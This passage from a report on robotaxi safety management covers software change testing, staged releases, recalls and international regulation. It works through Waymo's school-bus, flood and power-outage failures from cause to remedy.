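|---|---|---|
| New text on the passenger screen | The driving computer, if the two share hardware | Check that they are separate, then run a small regression set |
| Corrected map of one street | Paths and speeds on that street | Simulate drives along the street in both directions |
| Lower alarm threshold in the monitor | False alarms, and the drivers behind | Silent running and simulated traffic |
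| Retrained detector | Tracking, planning and the monitor's catch rate | All detector and monitor tests, then closed-loop tests of the whole car |
| New camera | Everything that learned from images | Nearly all tests, starting with new recordings |

Components can affect one another in ways that a diagram of the software doesn't show. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a car's detector places pedestrians 20 cm too far away, and the planning team has enlarged its safety margin to compensate. A new detector that measures the distance correctly makes the car too cautious. If an engineer then removes the extra margin and the company later goes back to the old detector, the car passes people too closely.

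Components that exchange no data can still slow each other down if they share a processor. If a larger detector delays the planner by 30 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels another 42 cm before it responds. The same delay could make the monitor's alarm miss its 0.3-second limit.

Engineers can overlook such links, so they should add a random sample from the whole test suite to the tests they selected. If an update breaks one scenario in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including a broken one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

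Changes outside the car need the same treatment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain. For example, if the owner of a car park wants to add a ramp, someone has to check before it is finished whether the cars can use it.

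### A fast fix or the full test cycle

A known fault puts pressure on the company to release a repair quickly. Suppose the fault injures someone once in ten weeks on average, the full test cycle takes six weeks and a shortened one takes a week. Releasing the repair five weeks earlier prevents 0.5 injuries on average. Now suppose the shortened tests have a 10% chance of missing a new fault that would injure one person a week for four weeks before anyone noticed. That adds 0.4 injuries on average. (All these figures are invented.)

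The two options are almost equal, and the 10% is little more than a guess. The company can do better than either by keeping its cars out of the dangerous situation during the full six weeks of testing. This avoids most of the injuries from the old fault and adds no new software, though passengers lose part of the service. A fast fix makes more sense if the change is simple and has predictable effects, such as a lower maximum speed. It also makes more sense if the company can't avoid the situation without stopping the whole fleet, though the company should at least consider doing that.

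### Staged release, rollback and withdrawal

In a staged release, a company installs new software on a few cars and waits before updating the rest. If 5% of the larger fleet gets the update for a week, those cars drive 50,000 miles. By the 3/N rule, a week without an unnecessary emergency stop shows only that the rate is probably below 60 per million miles, which is 30 times the normal rate. Staged release can therefore catch gross errors, such as cars stopping at every green light, but it can easily miss small increases in rare events.

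Monitoring a software update works better with common events than with rare ones. If cars normally brake hard 500 times per million miles, updated cars that drive 50,000 miles in the first week should do so about 25 times, and a rise to 50 would be obvious. The company should compare the updated cars with cars running the old version in the same city and week, so that rain or a football match affects both groups.

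Rollback means reinstalling the previous version. It is quick only if the company has kept the map, camera settings and monitor thresholds for that version and has practised the switch. Cars should change versions while parked. Rollback also brings back the faults that the update fixed, and the old safety case may have expired or may assume traffic without scooters.

The company should withdraw a safety method if the method has lost the inputs it needs, if retraining can't bring it back within its limits, or if its false alarms cause more harm than it prevents. The company should also set a deadline for explaining a serious alarm, and stop counting the method as evidence in the safety case if the deadline passes without an explanation. Switching off the pedestrian monitor would leave one unflagged miss every 10,000 km, ten times the limit, so the cars would have to stop driving in those conditions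 until the company had a better detector or another monitor.

### International rules

The United Nations has agreed on rules for automated driving systems that apply after a vehicle is on sale, but the version that countries use to approve vehicles is not yet in force. Countries voted on two nearly identical texts on 24 June 2026. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

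The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026 that the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Thirteen of the 62 members would have to object to block it. The June vote was unanimous among those present, so the regulation will very probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

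Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life and, as UN News (2026) reports, continuously monitor and report its performance. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation connects this monitoring to the safety case by requiring manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. The cars must also store data that investigators can retrieve in a standard format.

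The draft sets no numerical performance limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but two manufacturers could set different alarm limits for the same event. A guidance document should help authorities judge these limits. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) show that the forum can't adopt it before March 2027, so the first manufacturers may apply for approval without it.

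### Rules in the European Union and Great Britain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires a manufacturer to notify the authorities without delay of a crash that happened while the automated system was driving if someone needed medical help, an airbag opened or the damage exceeded a threshold. The manufacturer has one month to report certain other events that it needs to remedy, such as the system driving outside its operational design domain or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary.

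The manufacturer must show in a yearly report that the system's performance is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale. It has to give the figures per hour or per kilometre, which lets the authority calculate rates. The list for this report covers 11 kinds of event, including misuse by passengers, maintenance problems and newly discovered scenarios. The list is a useful starting point for a company's own indicators, but a fault like the one with the scooters could do most of its harm between two yearly reports.

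The European Commission kept these duties when it amended the regulation in March 2026. Driverless vehicles approved under the EU's small-series scheme are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year, and the Commission intends to lift the limit for valet parking first. The limit works a little like a staged release because it restricts how many vehicles can share an undiscovered fault.

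Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its system depends on later regulations. Each approved vehicle will have an authorised self-driving entity that is responsible for how it drives. According to the International Transport Forum, this entity can be the manufacturer, a software company or a joint venture. The government will be able to demand data and to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. As of June 2025, the government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027 and to allow small driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

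### Rules in the United States

The US has no national approval system for automated cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act if it finds a defect. The vote in Geneva doesn't change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process afterwards and may decide that it can't adopt the text. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not write it into its regulations. The firm adds that federal law requires US safety standards to be specific and objective, while the UN text is less prescriptive. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would give NHTSA more authority over automated vehicles.

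Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under a standing order. Since an amendment in June 2025, they have had five days to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or a pedestrian is hit, and they report less serious ones monthly. The order doesn't require mileage, so if a company's crashes double, NHTSA can't tell whether its driving has doubled too. The International Transport Forum recommends that authorities collect data on distances driven and driving environments along with incident reports, and suggests that near misses may be worth reporting too. Adding mileage to the US order would probably be the cheapest improvement to any of these systems.

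California can take a company's driverless cars off the road by suspending its permit, without waiting for a recall. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has also allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company can use these notices as an additional indicator, which doesn't depend on its own sensors.

### Do recalls suit software?

In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, inform the owners and repair the cars free of charge. The law was written for parts such as brakes and airbags, but it also applies when the repair is a software update. After Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 to change their driver-assistance software, Elon Musk objected that "recall" was an outdated and wrong word for an over-the-air update.

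The word "recall" misleads people, since nobody has to return the car. The number of vehicles recalled is also a poor guide to the danger, because even a minor fault affects every car with the same software. Waymo owned the robotaxis it recalled over flooded roads, so it had no private owners to inform.

The more serious objection is that investigations are slow compared with software releases. A company that releases software every six weeks will put out eight or nine versions during a year-long investigation. A recall notice describes a defect in particular versions and doesn't show whether a later update has brought it back. NHTSA also doesn't approve the repair in advance, so the repair can introduce a new regression.

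Defects are also hard to define in a learned system. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a US appeals court held that a vehicle can be defective if a significant number of its parts fail in normal use. Every pedestrian detector misses some people, and no federal standard sets the miss rate that counts as a defect. A company can therefore call the same update a repair or an ordinary improvement, and it has a commercial reason to call it an improvement.

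That is also the best argument for keeping recalls. In 2021 Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them detect emergency vehicles' lights in the dark, and NHTSA asked why it had not filed a recall. Without the duty to file, outsiders might never learn that a fault existed. A recall also lets the regulator check the repair. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their checks on driver attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing.

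Europe controls some updates before their release. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved and contact them if it does. This catches some problems that a recall would address too late, but if every retrained network needed a new approval, urgent repairs would also be delayed. The UN group behind the new regulation has listed "system updates and thresholds" for further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

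The two approaches could work together. Companies would keep filing recalls for known dangers and also give the regulator a log of every release, showing which tests they repeated and the indicator values before and after. The regulator could then see whether an old fault had returned, and require advance approval only when an update changed the operational design domain, the sensors or the structure of the driving software. A company that retrained its detector to recognise scooters could release the update after running its own full tests, but would have to show the regulator how many riders the old version had missed.

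## Three robotaxi failures worked through from cause to remedy

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, entered flooded roads and blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. They hit nobody at the buses, the car in the most serious flood was empty, and the power cut mainly caused delays. We can therefore learn almost nothing about these failures from Waymo's low injury-crash rate. Waymo also drives more than its competitors and is better documented, so their absence from this section doesn't mean they do better.

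### The release that made cars pass school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this and to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these two aims came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove them on to clear the road.

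| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it on most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph, then continues before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| October | Engineers notice that such events have increased, and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a repair outside the normal release cycle |
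| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

The priority-vehicle rule had caused no known trouble of this kind before, and better predictions normally make a car safer. Combining them caused a regression, but an engineer who tested either one alone might have found nothing wrong.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. US rules require companies to report crashes, and there had been no crash. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a report from Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car had come out of a side street, stopped, and then driven around the front of a school bus and along its far side while students were getting off. This happened on 22 September, the same day as Waymo's first known event. The car in that event only slowed down rather than stopping,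 so there may have been two events that day.

Before the release, a change-impact analysis should have identified every rule that uses the new predictions. Waymo could then have replayed recordings of its cars waiting for school buses and counted how often the new software planned to drive on. Replay suits this fault because the error is visible as soon as the software decides to move, before anyone else could react.

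The number of recordings needed depends on how rare the fault was. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, about one encounter in 1,800 led to a traffic citation during the seven weeks in which the 12 citations in the recall report occurred. By the 3/N rule, replaying 5,400 encounters, or less than two weeks of driving, would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

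A staged release would have been much less likely to reveal it. Suppose 5% of the fleet had run the new software for the four weeks before mid-September. At the later citation rate, those cars would have received 0.34 citations on average, and would have had a 71% chance of receiving none.

A runtime monitor might also have stopped the cars. In 2026, Waymo described one that blocks any planned path that breaks traffic law, and passing a stopped school bus is illegal. Waymo hasn't said whether the monitor existed in that form in autumn 2025, whether it had a rule for school buses, or whether it made the same mistake as the planner.

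Conflicts between aims may be a wider problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, in some cases because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The failure to stay stopped sounds a lot like the fault with the buses, but it may have a different cause. A company with 30 driving rules has 435 pairs that could conflict, few enough to test in simulation.

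### Why the counts differ

Waymo and the school districts give different numbers of violations because they count different things.

| Count | Who counted | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations that it linked to this fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 | Austin's school district | All violations from the start of the school year to 19 November |
| 24 | Austin's school district | All violations from the start of the school year to mid-January 2026 |
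| 6 | Atlanta's school district | All violations from May to 11 November 2025 |

By mid-November, the two districts together had reported 25 violations, about twice Waymo's figure. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates Atlanta's first reports to May, three months before the faulty release, so something else must have caused any violation that early. Austin's school year began in August, so its count also covers weeks when most cars still had the older software.

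The recall covers a fault in which a car stops or slows down and then continues too soon, but the districts also report violations that don't match it. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's head of school transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, says some cars didn't stop at all before they reached the bus.

Even Waymo's count of 12 leaves out the company's first known event, which led to no citation. Citations therefore understate the number of violations, and the gap may vary between cities. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, so few violations there should go unrecorded, but a district without cameras depends on someone noticing and reporting the car.

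Reports that the repair failed in November also need care, because some or all of the cars involved may not have had it yet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes five Austin incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software. But the district counted these from Waymo's letter of 5 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the repair until 17 November. The 20th citation is stronger evidence that the repair failed. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received this citation by 1 December, so the violation probably happened after every car had the repair.

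### A four-hour test

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they tested for four hours. Two or three more violations followed.

The test had little chance of finding a rare fault. If each car had passed a bus every five minutes, there would have been 96 encounters. Even the unrepaired software, with one citation in about 1,800 encounters, would have had about a 95% chance of completing all 96 without an error. A staged test is more useful for checking a specific suspicion, such as that the cars don't recognise the stop arm on one make of bus. Neither Waymo nor the district has published what they tested or what happened, so outsiders can't tell whether the test covered the conditions of the later violations.

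The district had already asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children get on and off buses, but Waymo refused. The restriction would have interrupted part of the service but protected the children while engineers worked out why violations were continuing. A narrower version, such as routing cars away from streets with bus stops at those hours, might have been acceptable to both sides.

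### The remote assistant's wrong answer

One of the January violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus facing the other way. The bus had stopped for students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

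The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it. Nobody was hurt.

The November repair may have worked perfectly here, since the car stopped and stayed stopped until it had an answer. Waymo had removed one cause of passing buses, but tests of the driving software alone would not have found another, a mistake by a person in Michigan. A safety claim about school buses should therefore limit how often a car passes a stopped bus for any reason, including human error.

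Waymo could have measured the assistants' error rate beforehand by mixing recordings with known answers into their normal work. If they answered 3,000 school bus questions without one wrong "No", the true rate of such errors would probably be below 0.1%. Some recordings should be difficult, with low sun or other vehicles in front of the bus, and the assistants shouldn't know which questions are tests.

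A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". It may let the car drive past children who are crossing the road, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait a little longer than it needs to. A car that has stopped because it detected a possible school bus should therefore need more than a single "No" before it moves. Asking a second assistant would help, but two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake. If each is wrong in 1% of cases, both will therefore be wrong in more than the 0.01% of cases that independent errors would give.

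The NTSB hasn't published what the assistant could see, how long the answer took, or how often assistants make this mistake. It was still determining the probable cause when it released this account in March.

### Whether the school bus repair worked

The early evidence of improvement was weak. Austin recorded 19 violations in roughly 13 school weeks up to 19 November, or 1.5 a week, and five more in the next five school weeks or so, or one a week. Even if nothing had improved, a count that low would occur by chance about one time in four.

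Peña nevertheless told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. Nobody outside Waymo can check that claim, because the company hasn't published how many stopped buses its cars meet in Austin. Human drivers do set a low standard, as Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of that total, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic.

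On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query starts an investigation and does not establish that the repair failed.

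A difference in the vehicle counts is also unexplained. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo repaired all 2,895 vehicles, while the recall report gives 3,067. Waymo may have corrected its figure or taken some cars out of service.

How much does Waymo's quiet period prove? The 12 citations came within about 7.1 weeks, a rate of 1.7 a week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen to a tenth of that, Waymo needs a period of T weeks without a citation, where

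3 / T = 0.17, so T ≈ 18 weeks

These weeks must have the same number of school bus encounters as before, so holidays don't count. If Waymo had started counting on 17 November 2025, the 18 school weeks would have ended around mid-April. One citation during that time would have raised the requirement to about 28 weeks.

If the last citation came at the end of March, about 20 school weeks passed before the query began. That is just enough to support a tenfold reduction, and Waymo's growing fleet probably met more buses per week than in 2025, which strengthens the result. The main weakness is that the starting rate is based on only 12 citations. The true rate could have been as low as 0.9 a week, and showing a tenfold reduction from there would take 34 weeks, almost a full school year.

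NHTSA's statement and Waymo's reply can both be true. If NHTSA counted the same 12 events before the repair, "most" would mean at least 13 happened afterwards. If nearly all of those happened by the end of March, in about 15 school weeks, the cars were still passing buses at around half the old rate during the winter. In that case, the November repair solved only part of the problem and later changes did more. But NHTSA may have counted differently, and it hasn't published the dates that would settle the question. Waymo could help by publishing every violation it knows of, with its date, software version and cause, along with the number of encounters each week.

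### Cars that saw the water and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports.

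The recall covers software from March 2022 onwards, so the weakness had probably existed for four years. Unlike the school bus fault, it was a generalisation failure, which emerged when the cars encountered severe flooding on a fast road. The car had detected the danger, so a better water detector alone would not have prevented the accident. TransFuser++ failed in a similar way on a blocked road in the Fail2Drive tests.

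Waymo hasn't explained why its cars slowed for floods on faster roads but didn't stop. The risk of false alarms may be part of the reason. Most water on a road is a harmless puddle, and a car that stops for one on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. The decision to stop also has to come early. A car at 40 mph needs about 49 metres to stop, assuming half a second to react and braking of 4 m/s² on a wet surface. From that distance, its sensors view the water at a very shallow angle, which makes the depth hard to judge.

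Waymo could have found the weakness on a test track with a shallow basin. Engineers would raise the water level in steps, drive the car towards the basin at 25 and 40 mph, and record the depth at which it stops in half the runs. If the car never stopped at 40 mph, they would have found the fault without losing a car. A simulator could test more roads, but it would reveal the fault only if it represented deep water realistically and counted driving into it as a failure.

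### Limits that depended on the forecast

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the accident and filed the recall of 3,791 vehicles within two weeks. The restrictions were an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. They narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the cars responded to water. This was a sensible first step because Waymo could apply it within hours without putting untested driving software on the road.

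The limits failed in Atlanta on 20 May, when several cars got stuck in flooded streets. Waymo said the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued an alert, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo's weather monitoring uses these alerts among other inputs. In San Antonio, by contrast, two flash flood warnings were in force on the day of the accident, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo's earlier limits had apparently allowed cars onto a fast road that day despite the warnings. Stricter limits could fix that problem, but they can't help when flooding starts before the warning.

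The newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was in one of the Atlanta cars and got stuck three times. A remote agent had to reverse the car out of the water twice. Between those two rescues, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If her description is right, this was a different fault from the one in the recall, because the San Antonio car had slowed down. The Atlanta car may not have detected the water at all.

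Waymo could have tested the limits on past storms before relying on them. Cities record emergency calls about flooded streets, and the weather service records its alerts. For each storm, engineers could check whether the limits would have cleared the cars from the area before the first street flooded. If the limits would have come too late in three of 20 storms, the assumption register should contain an entry such as "the limits take effect before streets flood", with a plan for the storms in which they don't. For example, the first car to meet deep water could warn all the others nearby. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods from other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

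After Atlanta, Waymo temporarily suspended service in six southern cities. On 18 November 2026, seven months after the interim remedy, several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had tracked this storm in advance and taken some cars off the road before it paused the service, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

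The registry entry describes one car that blocked a flooded intersection and another that was disabled. The first may have stopped in front of the water, which is the correct response even though it blocks the street, but the second may have repeated the failure by driving in.

The public record also doesn't establish whether Waymo had finished the final remedy by November. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report describing that remedy. To show convincingly that it works, Waymo would need to report the depth and speed at which its cars now stop, and the number of false stops for puddles.

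### A power cut that reached every car at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation rose sharply and a backlog developed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them in intersections.

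SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stoppages, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars, which means many cars stopped more than once. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials count a stoppage if it lasted at least two minutes. A three-minute wait therefore counts the same as blocking a street for an hour.

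Each car was capable of what it had to do, but hundreds needed the same help within a few hours. Independent remote requests are usually spread out over time, which is why one operator could serve 1,200 cars in the earlier example, where each car raised one false alarm every ten hours. If all 1,200 ask for their 30 seconds of help at the same moment, the last one waits ten hours.

A smaller overload is enough to cause long delays. The queue grows whenever the number of requests per hour, multiplied by the hours each one takes, is greater than the number of assistants on duty. If each request takes two minutes, 20 assistants can answer 600 an hour. If 900 arrive, 300 are still waiting after the first hour, and a new request has to wait half an hour. A stationary car also blocks the cars behind it, which may then request help too and make the queue longer.

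Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, a precaution that was safe for each car became unsafe for the city. This was an unusual kind of timeliness decay, because it didn't require any change in the traffic rules or in the cars' response to a dark signal. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher behind UL 4600, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

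The earlier check would have been a load test of the whole service. Engineers could simulate 800 cars in a district where every signal is dark, send the cars' requests to the system the assistants actually use, and measure how long the answers take. They could increase the number of requests until the wait became unacceptable, then record that number of requests in the assumption register. The test should include the hotline for police and firefighters, which failed under the same load. The city's emergency staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

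The published numbers don't fully explain the backlog. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If the 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 11 p.m., there were about 640 an hour. Even if each had needed a one-minute check, only about 11 assistants would have been busy on average. Requests may have peaked in the evening or taken much longer than a minute, and only some of the 70 may have been on duty. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, so some cars may have had trouble reaching an assistant.

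Waymo could clear this up but has been reluctant to. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company withheld the number of stoppages from the public at a state regulator's conference in January 2026. At a city hearing in March, Waymo still declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many cars there are per remote assistant, or when it would have more capacity for emergencies.

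As a remedy, Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars cross dark intersections without asking an assistant to confirm. This removes the bottleneck but also a human check. The recordings from December should show whether the check was worth having. If assistants confirmed 3,000 crossings and never had to stop a car from making a mistake, such mistakes probably occur in fewer than one crossing in 1,000. Waymo hasn't published how often assistants intervened.

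The message also has to reach the cars. If another power cut takes down the mobile network, a car may receive neither the message nor an answer from an assistant. It then needs its own rule, such as treating a dark signal as a four-way stop after a minute without a reply, or pulling over before the intersection. Waymo can test that rule by disconnecting a few cars from the network on a closed course with dark signals.
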